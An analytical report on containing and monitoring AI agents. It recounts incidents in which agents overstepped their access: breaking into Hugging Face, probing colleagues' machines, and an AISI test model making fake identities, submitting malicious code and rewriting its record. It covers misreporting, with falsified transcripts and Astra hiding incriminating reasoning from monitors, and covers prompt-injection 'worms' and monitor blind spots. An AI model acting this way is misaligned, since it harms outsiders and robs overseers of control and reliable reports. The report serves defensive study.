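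Anthropic's engineers had thought of the list of approved destinations as the places Claude was allowed to contact. They now suggest treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a destination gives the agent every function it can reach there. Anthropic's service answers requests to the model, but it also stores files for anyone with an account, so when the engineers approved it for model requests, they also approved the file storage.

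This makes an allowlist harder to write than it looks. Whoever writes one has to know everything each service can do, and check again when the service changes. Anthropic warns that a tool hosted by someone else can change its behavior at any time after a company approves it.

The same problem affects ordinary web software. In October 2026, Willison described how an attack on ChatGPT by the security firm Parameter Labs could steal private data from signed-in users who opened a shared link. OpenAI had restricted which sites could supply code to the page, but it had approved YouTube, and a function there helped the attack succeed. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

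Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a checkpoint that accepts a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the credential issued for that user's session. The checkpoint has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The rule now covers whose account the agent is using as well as which address it is contacting. This result supports the containment approach, because the fix is deterministic and doesn't require anyone to guess what Claude was trying to do.

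Anthropic argues that defenses based on the model could not have helped, because there was nothing unusual to detect. It also warns that once hidden instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized request. This is a serious problem for a monitor that reads only a list of actions. Trajectory-level monitoring has more evidence, because the full record also includes the malicious file and the user's original request, which did not involve uploading anything.

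### A test with internet access

In July 2026 AISI tested the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The model attacked a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. According to CoSAI, it created two fake identities, submitted malicious code, tried to deceive people connected with the project and rewrote the record of its changes when someone challenged it. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

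CoSAI classes this as a containment failure because the agent reached systems it should not have been able to reach. But the testers had turned on the internet access themselves. CoSAI reports that the agent also evaded some network controls, so the case is only partly an example of harm through permitted access. Much of what the agent did required no break-in, since open-source projects commonly accept proposals from strangers and people can usually open an account without proving who they are. The gym's software could have blocked the cancellation by checking a name, but a project that welcomes outside contributions can't reject a dishonest one until someone has judged its contents.

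One possible excuse for a model in such a test is that it thinks the target is fictional. Anthropic had cited false information about the setting when it first explained its own models' break-ins. AISI tested this excuse by replaying the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

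So the model could often recognize the harm when asked about it, but being told that the victim was real didn't make it stop. A lab should not count on a sentence in the instructions to protect outsiders from this model. However, the replay was itself a test, so if the model doubted that the victim was real, it may have had good reason. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is uncertain how much of their improvement would carry over to a situation they believed was real.

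Containment could have helped here by letting the agent read the web without posting to it. *17,600 Actions*, from Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, recommends separating read permission from write permission and requiring explicit authorization for actions that affect other systems. A read-only connection should have prevented the fake accounts and the malicious submission. It would also stop a coding agent from contributing to outside projects, which is a normal part of software work. Instead, a lab could allow that agent to contribute only to named projects and only from one account labeled as an agent's, though someone would still have to check the code for anything malicious.

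### Agents that influence other agents

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes a problem that arises even when every agent has its own sandbox. In a passage that Willison quotes, he starts with the OpenAI agents that left instructions for one another in the shared package service. The agents were in separate sandboxes, but the instructions changed what the recipients did.

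Green compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. An agent worm would need a text that hijacks an agent and an agent that would pass the text to another. He then imagines email, Slack or shared documents in place of the package service, and personal agents belonging to different people in place of the training runs. A worm would need the same two things there. Each agent might stay within its permissions throughout, because an email assistant is meant to read and send messages.

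According to Green, OpenAI's alignment researchers have found that models will pass on such self-replicating instructions, though nobody had seen this happen outside tests when he wrote. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed that harmful text can spread through instruction files that agents keep from one session to the next. A one-paragraph warning reduced the spread to nearly zero.

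That is encouraging, and a paragraph is easy to add. But the warning only influences the model, so it is a probabilistic defense, and an attacker who knows about it can try to write around it. Even a low hijacking rate may be too high when agents have many contacts. Suppose each hijacked agent sends the text to 200 others and 1% of them fall for it. Each hijacking then causes two more, and the number keeps doubling until the text starts reaching agents that already have it. At a rate of 0.1%, each hijacking would cause only 0.2 more on average, and the outbreak would die out. Limiting how many recipients an agent can contact would therefore help as much as a better warning.

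Green's argument applies more to products than to training. A lab can remove shared storage from its training environment or give each agent a separate copy. The lab has less control once agents are online. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and made some edits under a name that imitated the administrator's. An offline training environment would block that route too. But a personal agent that can't exchange messages with anyone outside is of little use, so its developer has to accept that strangers' text will reach it.

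Companies can also create this problem inside one product. Anthropic points out that a main agent may ask a sub-agent to read untrusted material, such as a web page, and report back. If the main agent trusts the report more than the original page because it came from its own sub-agent, instructions hidden in the page become more credible when the sub-agent repeats them.

### Permissions that name a person, a resource and a limit

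The best reply from the containment side is to make permissions more specific. CoSAI wants them to specify the person the agent is acting for, the particular resource it may use and the conditions that apply, as well as the type of action. In Andrew's case, the permission might let the agent, acting for Andrew, book and cancel only his own reservations, no further ahead than the gym allows and for no more than one class a day. Software that the agent can't alter would check every request against the whole permission. A request to cancel a stranger's place would fail whatever the agent's reason for making it.

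The permission should also narrow when one agent passes work to another. If Andrew's agent asks a second agent to look up class times, the second agent should be able to read the timetable and do nothing else. Without such a rule, CoSAI warns, a sub-agent can be in a perfect sandbox and still inherit all of its parent's authority.

This rule also partly answers Green. A message from another agent should carry no more authority than its sender has. During the Hugging Face breach, an agent treated another agent's "GO" as authorization to attack. Under CoSAI's rule, the message would have authorized nothing, because the sender had no right to approve an attack. But a hijacked agent could still misuse its own permissions, so the rule would limit a worm's damage without necessarily stopping its spread.

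Some limits on an agent's access already exist. Cowork lets the user choose whether the agent can read a shared folder, change it, or change it without deleting anything. It also gives the agent a limited credential for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own credential. But CoSAI noted in 2026 that several of the controls it recommends were still only planned at the leading labs.

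Other companies' services are the main obstacle. CoSAI wants a request to fail if the service receiving it can't enforce the narrower permission. The gym's system had no working check on who could cancel a reservation, so under a strict reading of the rule, Andrew's agent couldn't cancel even his own classes. A checkpoint on Andrew's side could keep a list of his reservations and allow the agent to cancel only those, much as Anthropic's checkpoint accepts only its own session's credential. But somebody would have to build and maintain a checkpoint for each service the agent uses.

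Another choice is whether the agent acts under its own identity or its user's. CoSAI wants every agent to have its own verified identity. Anthropic is undecided between that and treating the agent as an extension of its user, and expects some mixture. A separate identity would make it easier to trace an action to an agent and cut off that agent's access, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible. Legal experts cited by 紫牛新闻 say it is unclear in Australia whether the user, the AI developer or the maker of the faulty software would be liable in a case like Andrew's.

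### What finer rules would catch

The gym is a convenient place to test this reply because its task is simple. The first two actions in the table happened, and the other two are invented.

| What the agent does | A rule that would stop it | What still needs judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancels a stranger's place | Cancel only the user's own reservations | Nothing, if the check works |
| Books classes beyond the gym's limit | Book only within the gym's dates | Nothing, if the check works |
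| Reserves every class that week to keep Andrew's options open | Book at most one class a day | Whether Andrew really wants two |
| Writes to people ahead of Andrew with a false story so that they give up their places | Send no messages to other members | Whether a message is honest, if the job requires messages |

The first two rules depend on facts that software can look up, such as the name on a reservation. The first also stays the same from one request to the next, because no request from Andrew should let his agent cancel a stranger's place. Christodorescu and colleagues are right that an agent's permissions should otherwise depend on what the user has just asked for. Finer authorization is therefore especially good at protecting other people's property, and a lab or service can write many of those rules once.

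The third rule works less well. A limit of one class a day would prevent the agent from filling up the timetable, but it would also stop Andrew from trying two classes on a Saturday. He could raise the limit for that day, but that would interrupt him again. To get the decision right without asking him, the agent or a reviewer would need to know what he was trying to do.

A ban on messaging other members seems sensible for a gym assistant, but an agent that arranges meetings needs permission to message strangers, and that permission would cover lies as well as polite requests. The fake identities in AISI's test raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

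Human approval can cover some of these gaps. Docker wants people to explicitly authorize destructive actions, but not every action, because approving everything defeats much of the purpose of an agent and leads to approval fatigue. If OpenClaw had asked before removing the stranger, Andrew would probably have refused, since he tried to reverse the removal as soon as he learned of it. But it is hard to know which actions need approval. Andrew's agent discovered that the cancellation was permanent only after making it. A cautious rule would treat any change to someone else's records as permanent unless the agent's developer has established that it can be reversed.

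An agent with precise permissions can still make a bad decision about the right resource. A rule that named the customer, the machine and the action would still have let Microsoft's operations agent shut down the virtual machine. Someone had to review how the agent had reached its decision to find out that it had skipped two safety checks.

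## How well monitoring works and what it costs

Microsoft's engineers found that an agent had skipped two safety checks. An AI monitor might catch similar lapses across thousands of agents. It is hard to know how reliably monitors do this, because nearly all the published results come from the labs that built them, and many involve misbehavior the labs already knew about.

### Tests on past misbehavior

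Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model in the summer of 2026, it reconstructed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved and replayed them with the new safeguards. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and it rated all the missed actions low-severity. It did not say how many sessions it replayed or how many actions the safeguards missed.

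It described three of the misses. In one, the model started a second agent with fewer restrictions than the job required. In another, it found that something it had been using was gone, began exploring its user's other machines, and tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. In the third, it ran a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

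"Low-severity" fairly describes the outcomes of these cases, but it describes the model's behavior less well. Accessing colleagues' machines for no good reason is a mild form of the behavior that led to the Hugging Face breach. The third case did no damage only because the command failed. A lab that wants early warning of a dangerous tendency should probably count both the unneeded access and the failed command as serious misses.

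The second result is OpenAI's conclusion that if its current chain-of-thought monitors had been running, they would have paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents reached the production servers on July 11, so the page would have come by July 10, at least nine days before the alarm that led OpenAI to stop the runs.

Both results benefited from hindsight, which makes them weaker evidence. OpenAI had designed the July safeguards in response to failures like the ones it replayed. For its review of the breach, it used the investigation's findings to make its monitor better at recognizing the kinds of behavior involved, and it does not say how much of the predicted early warning depended on those improvements. A more useful test would use new failures that did not inform the design of the safeguards or the monitor.

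When OpenAI replayed the old sessions, it already knew that something had gone wrong in each of them, so the test could show misses but revealed little about false alarms. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way during the replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. OpenAI separately ran its auto-review system, which checks agents' actions in its products, on some transcripts from the breach. It found that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions, but did not report how often the system flags harmless ones.

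A timely page might not have changed the outcome, since responders had looked at the message board in June and let the run continue.

The escape of September 20 is better evidence for monitoring, because the monitors flagged the agent within 15 minutes during a live run, when nobody knew what to look for. But one success can't establish a catch rate, since OpenAI might never have learned of an escape that its monitors missed.

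### The same models under production settings

OpenAI's most impressive result is about prevention more than detection. After the breach, it built an evaluation that measures how readily a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) could reduce that tendency more than 100-fold.

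This is strong evidence that a model's surroundings affect its behavior, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would catch the attacks that remain. OpenAI also published the ratio without the underlying rates. If half of the agents attacked infrastructure in the original setup, a figure invented here for illustration, a hundredfold drop would leave one in 200, or six of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board. Six agents would have had far less computing power and fewer partners, but during the breach a single agent's discovery often helped many others.

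The comparison also changed the harness and the instructions together, so another lab can't tell which to copy. OpenAI has not reported how many ExploitGym tasks the models solve with the ChatGPT settings. If they solve about as many as they do without them, a lab would have little reason to run such tests any other way. If they solve far fewer, a lab would have to choose between a safer test and a more informative one.

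### Many chances to fail

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's automatic mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. But this figure applies to single actions, and a harmful project usually takes several.

If an agent takes three overeager steps and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each, it misses all three only about 0.5% of the time. A monitor that can pause the session after any of these steps therefore does much better over the whole session than on a single action. But the misses probably aren't independent. A classifier that fails to recognize one suspicious command may miss similar commands for the same reason, and an agent can change its approach after a check blocks it, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Later chances to catch the agent also don't help if the first step does the harm, as it did when the gym agent cancelled a stranger's place.

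Repetition also helps an attacker. If 100 prompt injection attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 each had an independent 0.1% chance, the rate Anthropic reported for a single attempt, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

Anthropic's actual figure for 100 adaptive attempts was 5–6%. That is lower than we would expect from 100 independent attempts, even though an adaptive attacker learns. This may be because some situations are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attacks have a 2% chance of success per attempt in 6% of test situations and never work in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.12%, but after 100 attempts it is only about 5.2%, because most of the attempts are made in situations where no attack works.

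Rounding could also explain much of the gap. A single-attempt success rate of 0.06% might be reported as roughly 0.1%, and with a true rate of 0.06%, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 5.8% of the time. So the comparison doesn't show that adapting is useless to an attacker, but it does show that a defense can look nearly perfect on one attempt and still fail about one time in 18 against someone who keeps trying.

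These are failures of the model to resist an attack, but the same arithmetic applies to any imperfect check. A monitor can limit the number of attempts, for example by detecting the third and pausing the session, whereas a filter that silently blocks a request leaves the agent free to try again. This gives monitoring an advantage against persistent agents, as long as someone or something acts on the alert.

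### The trouble with false alarms

Most of the work that agents do is harmless, which makes the harmful sessions hard to find. As a made-up example, suppose a lab runs one million agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. If its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it will flag 90 harmful sessions and about 5,000 harmless ones.

When harmful sessions are rare, even a monitor with a low error rate produces mostly false alarms. If a monitor caught 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless ones, then in one million sessions, 100 of them harmful, it would catch 90, miss ten, and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones. About one alert in 57 would point to a harmful session. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about 850 hours to check them all, or roughly five months of full-time work.

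A second check can help a lot. Suppose a slower, more capable monitor examines every alert, keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 98% of the false ones:

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 90 | about 5,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 100 |

People would now have fewer than 200 alerts to read, and almost half of them would be real, but the monitors would miss another four or five cases. This calculation assumes that the second monitor doesn't share the first one's blind spots, which is doubtful if a lab builds both from similar models.

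The scale in this example is modest. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that an earlier OpenAI system reviewed tens of millions of agent interactions. At the example's invented false-alarm rate of 0.5%, ten million harmless interactions would produce 50,000 false alarms. A lab at that scale needs a far lower rate, or it has to let software decide which alerts people read.

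False alarms matter much less where misbehavior is common. If 500 of 1,000 agents in a test were doing something harmful, the same monitor would produce 450 real alerts and two or three false ones. The Hugging Face breach was closer to this case, so it was relatively easy for a monitor to detect, at least once the agents had begun working together. It is much harder to spot a single employee's agent quietly mishandling a payroll file.

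Too many interruptions would also bring back approval fatigue. OpenAI made the first version of its July safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less. It says this did not weaken them. That is possible if the monitor improved, but raising the alert threshold alone would let more harmful sessions through. OpenAI has not published before-and-after rates that would show whether the safeguards weakened.

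### Finding out what the monitors missed

By October, OpenAI had broadened its testing. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. Tests on recorded incidents again have the problem of hindsight. Simulated attacks partly avoid this problem, but they can include only the kinds of misbehavior their designers thought of.

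Audits of ordinary traffic are the best answer in principle, because the auditors don't know beforehand which sessions contain a problem. But when failures are rare, auditors have to read many sessions to find one. In the example above, the first monitor misses ten harmful sessions in a million, so an auditor who picked sessions at random would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one of them. Another AI model could do most of the reading, but then the lab would need to know how much that model misses.

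Auditors can find more failures for the same effort by concentrating on sessions with sensitive access or unusual activity. But this targeted sample doesn't give a simple estimate of the miss rate across all sessions, so a lab should also audit some sessions chosen at random.

### Computing power, delay and staff time

In its August post on pacing model development, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers. Inference is the computing a model does to produce output, as opposed to the computing that adjusts the model during training. At that rate, a team with a fixed inference budget would spend about a sixth of it on monitoring and get about a sixth less work from its agents.

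The percentage is an average, and OpenAI says the cost varies substantially by workload. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports, citing a spokesperson, that the figure reflects internal research, so a business can't use it to determine what monitoring would add to the cost of a commercial agent. OpenAI limits the cost by running cheap detectors on everything and sending only suspicious activity to more expensive reviewers. A lab that had a large model read every transcript in full might pay considerably more.

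A 20% overhead is a lot for a research group short of computing power, but searching through old activity later can be expensive too. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of old data for unauthorized agent activity, after notifying more than 100 organizations. At a 20% overhead, the same money would pay for live monitoring of $2.5 million worth of inference a day. The comparison is rough, since the search covers a large backlog and will presumably end, whereas monitoring continues for as long as the agents run. Still, live monitoring might have prevented some of the harm that the search can only uncover afterward.

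Monitoring also leaves a delay before an agent is stopped. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. So an agent might keep going for an hour after the first flag, even when everything works as planned.

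That would have been fast enough to make a large difference at Hugging Face, where agents took most of a day to spread from one process to several clusters. It might have been too slow to stop OpenAI's long-running model from publishing its contest entry, because the model needed only an hour to get out. The July monitor can pause a session itself, which is quicker, but each false alarm then stops someone's work.

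In Claude Code and Cowork, software can inspect what a tool returns before the text reaches the model. The classifier that does this can be small and fast because it only has to spot hidden instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that the inspection is imperfect and adds delay, but prefers checking material before an agent acts on it to searching the logs later.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

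Much of the good news about monitoring depends on agents writing down what they are doing. During the breach, they often did so very frankly. One agent kept going after writing that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope", a statement that even a simple monitor could notice.

In its research showing the value of reading the chain of thought, OpenAI also found that models that reasoned longer tended to be easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not seem to make the reasoning meaningfully less informative. OpenAI described most of the leading models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so".

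Those findings came from older models, with a comparison group that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. Monitoring works less well on GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, can avoid incriminating itself in its written reasoning, and can evade internal monitors in sabotage tests. It also reports that the model attempts misconduct less often. That makes a lab safer on most days, but the cases that monitors need to catch are rarer and better hidden.

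OpenAI says the loss is mostly or entirely unrelated to recurrent depth, a new technique in Astra. The term generally means passing information through some of a model's layers repeatedly, which allows more computation before the model writes each word. Mowshowitz has doubts about this explanation. Whatever the cause, the estimate that monitors would have caught the Hugging Face breach early was based on models that described their plans openly, so it is a poor guide to how the same monitors would perform on Astra.

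OpenAI's newer system could reduce this dependence on written reasoning because it begins with detectors that examine a model's internal activity. A suspicious pattern there could trigger a closer look even if the text seems innocent. But the later reviewers still rely on the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available, and an alarm is hard for them to judge when it comes without a reason.

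A lab can also make monitoring easier by choosing a smaller model that reasons at greater length. OpenAI found that such a model can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more inference to do the same work, so the total cost of good monitoring may exceed the 20% that OpenAI spends on the monitors themselves. The extra expense could well be worthwhile for a task with sensitive access.

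A monitor is itself a model reading untrusted text, so instructions hidden in a session it reviews could influence it too. A similar risk arose after Anthropic's phishing exercise, when the testers posted the malicious prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive marker so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. To limit the harm hidden instructions could do through a monitor, the monitor should be able only to report or to pause the agent.

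### What a monitor never sees

Isolation can hide an agent's activity from defenders, as it did when Claude Cowork's virtual machine shut out corporate security software. A trajectory-level monitor can still get the model's reasoning and commands from the harness, but it may lack an independent record of what those commands did. A short command can start a program that opens hundreds of files, and the agent's transcript may mention only the command. Transcripts and independent records are most useful together, especially since METR found that agents in the Hugging Face breach had put false entries in some of their transcripts.

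A recorder inside the virtual machine would restore some visibility, but an agent that gained full control of the machine might be able to alter the recorder. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the Cowork protections that would survive such a takeover because they operate outside the machine. Sending each entry out of the machine immediately would at least protect the entries made before the takeover.

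Other blind spots come from gaps in coverage. In an October review, METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI has since said it patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026).

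Coverage limits how much any improvement to a monitor can help. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions it reviews but reviews only 80% of all sessions, it will catch about 72% of the harmful ones, assuming that harm is equally common in reviewed and unreviewed sessions. Raising the catch rate to 95% would bring the total to 76%, while reviewing every session with the original monitor would bring it to 90%. The assumption did not hold in July 2026. OpenAI had turned off the models' usual safeguards in the cyber evaluations that its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover.

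## What each approach tells a lab to do first

A lab can't install every safeguard at once. Engineers rebuilding a sandbox can't improve a monitor at the same time, and waiting for both may delay research for months. The lab therefore has to decide what to build first, when a run may go ahead, and what should make it stop. The answers depend on which approach the lab favors and where it is running the agent.

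### Priorities for each setting

The first table lists what the containment view implies. Its entries are inferences from the argument and from the failures of 2026, not any lab's official policy.

| Containment first | First investment | Go ahead when | Stop when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | An offline environment in which separate tasks share no services | The lab's strongest models have tried to break out and failed | An agent reaches the internet or another agent's task |
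| Evaluation | The same environment, with a test of every known route out before each run | The test shows that the machines are offline | Any unexpected connection appears, harmful or not |
| Internal use | A separate, short-lived login for each agent | The lab could tolerate the worst damage those permissions allow | An agent obtains access that nobody gave it |
| Customer release | Narrow permissions and few approved destinations by default | The lab could tolerate the worst damage under the default settings | Data leaves by a route that nobody approved |

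These stopping rules apply regardless of why the agent did something. If a machine that should be offline makes a connection, the run stops, even if the agent only downloaded a harmless file. This rule would have stopped OpenAI's training in May, when agents first got online, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

The rules give less protection in the last two rows, because an agent needs substantial access to do real work. In those cases the lab has to decide how much damage it could tolerate, which it can't determine from a list of permissions.

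The monitoring view leads to different priorities:

| Monitoring first | First investment | Go ahead when | Stop when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Monitors that read every run involving tools | The monitors catch misbehavior that testers have planted | Misbehavior becomes more common as training continues |
| Evaluation | The same monitors, and staff on call with authority to stop the run | Monitors cover every run and the staff have practiced stopping one | Staff can't quickly show that a severe alert is false |
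| Internal use | A monitor that can pause a session | Replays of past failures produce only minor misses | An agent keeps trying to get around a refusal |
| Customer release | Tests that resemble long, real tasks | The model has behaved well in limited internal use | Similar severe alerts appear across many customers |

These rules respond to what an agent is doing, so they can take effect before it gets through a boundary. A monitor could have paused OpenAI's long-running model as soon as it began disguising its actions from an automated check. But the rules depend on the monitor recognising that an action is significant. A monitor might well have rated the first note on the May message board, a request for a missing file, as trivial. The containment rule would have stopped the run anyway, because those agents should not have been able to exchange notes.

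A lab can use different approaches for different kinds of work. OpenAI did roughly that in November, when it prioritized sandboxes for research and close monitoring for internal use, where agents need access.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI began its response to the breach by shutting down the riskiest work, without first choosing between the two approaches. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also quarantined the weights of the research model that had led the attack. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever has them can run it.)

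The pause in reinforcement learning was narrower. It lasted two weeks and covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so the pause would not have covered it, though the quarantine did. A lab that copied only the pause would miss models of this kind.

OpenAI spent the two weeks on both approaches, hardening and attacking its own research environments while it extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. For that run it wanted evidence about behavior as well as safeguards, so smaller training runs and evaluations first had to show more clearly that the models were aligned.

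OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra, the model that became GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause on August 7 and said it would last until the work met stricter security controls. By August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads did not yet. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the new environments. This order makes sense because that work produces the evidence for later decisions, but it carries some risk because safety work can include the kind of attack test that went wrong in July.

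On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave a model its "Critical" cyber rating for the first time. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated "High", the level below, needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. The Hugging Face breach happened during development, but none of the models involved had a Critical rating. The framework also focuses on "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the breach fell far short of that. A lab could therefore have followed the framework fully and still had the accident. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together.

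The second pause followed the escape of September 20, which Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces to a configuration error. Eight days after the escape, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an organized argument from evidence about a system's risks, as in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says AI companies will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

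Even a rough safety case could help, because it would put the evidence about the sandbox, the monitors and the model in one place. To write one before the July 7 restart, OpenAI would have had to explain how agents had gained control of the package service and why they could not do it again. The writer might then have asked what the agents had been doing there. But OpenAI would still write the case, judge it and benefit from approving it.

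On October 23, 33 days after the escape, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models. Reuters reported that the company had first tightened security and barred internet access. In August, the condition for the largest run had been evidence of alignment, but the conditions OpenAI stressed in October were about containment. That emphasis fits the immediate cause of the escape, but it also means that outsiders know much more about the new environment than about any improvement in how the models behave inside it.

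### When monitoring is mandatory, and who has to stop a run

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored the work it considered most dangerous and left gaps elsewhere. In August, it switched to a rule based on capability. Monitors must now cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they must cover every use with tools, including ordinary work by employees.

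The rule closes the most obvious gap, since the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation with tools. It is also easy to apply once the lab knows how capable a model is, but labs often learn this late. OpenAI added the broader requirement for Astra only after it decided on August 7 that the model might be Critical. A cautious lab would apply the broader requirement to a new model from the start and relax it if tests put the model at a lower capability level.

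Risk also depends on what an agent can access. A weaker model with an administrator's password could do more damage than Astra in an isolated environment. A lab that borrows OpenAI's rule should add a second way for agents to qualify for monitoring, based on their access. Containment engineers already assess this when they work out the blast radius.

The rule for stopping is probably more important than the rule for coverage. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders who let the run continue on June 27 could not have shown that their alert was false. The rule also makes it much easier for an engineer to pause an expensive run.

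The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so it depends on someone classifying each alert correctly. It also depends on the shutdown working, and the automatic shutdown failed in September. A lab should therefore test the shutdown before it tests the model.

Labs also need a rule for restarting. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7 before its leaders understood what had happened. It has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. This would save time, but people should still decide when to restart, because they need to understand the cause first.

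OpenAI is trying to reduce the number of emergencies with new training on safe stopping, which rewards a model for correctly recognising that a task is broken instead of continuing. The company is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them, including other agents.

This training should help both approaches, because an agent that gives up when it should will try less often to get around the sandbox and will set off fewer alarms. The hard part is judging whether the agent was right to give up. A grader can easily reward an agent for reporting a missing file, since the lab can check whether the file is there. For a hard cyber task, the lab may not know whether a solution exists. If the grader rewards every agent that calls such a task impossible, agents may learn to say so whenever the work is difficult. If it never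 does, OpenAI's agents will still have no incentive to report that these tasks are impossible. A lab could begin with tasks that it has deliberately broken, then check whether agents behave the same way on tasks where nobody knows if a solution exists.

### Anthropic's evaluations and roadmap

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations in July. Its four break-ins all depended on an unintended internet connection. For these tests, the containment approach therefore implies that a lab should first give the machines no live internet access and prove this before every run.

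Anthropic doesn't run all of the tests itself, so its own rules aren't enough. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a post on a compliance company's blog, Anthropic has resumed outside cyber testing and now imposes security requirements on the evaluators. This addresses a weakness, because when two companies share a test, each can assume that the other has secured it. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular showed the harm this can cause.

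The best source for longer-term priorities is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals with deadlines. Anthropic hopes that publishing the deadlines will push its departments to work together. As of October 19, 2026, three of the goals concern how the company protects its systems and detects attacks.

The first is a broad program of security improvements, due by July 1, 2027, to protect model weights and training from tampering. Anthropic says security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", so it aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of fixes. In October it added the physical security of data centers and the security of the platforms its software runs on, because it is building more of its own data centers. This is traditional containment, although it is equally meant to keep attackers out.

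Anthropic also aims to have a system by January 1, 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement. The system will address customers' misuse of Claude, such as for espionage, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products. Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles the case for trajectory-level monitoring. Blocking individual outputs is not enough to stop a coordinated attack, because the evidence may be spread across many users and conversations.

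The goal closest to monitoring a lab's own agents has the same deadline. Anthropic wants an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. This could have led to earlier detection of the January break-in, which went unnoticed for seven months. But Anthropic describes the goal as "moving toward" that state, so outsiders will have trouble judging in January whether the company has met it.

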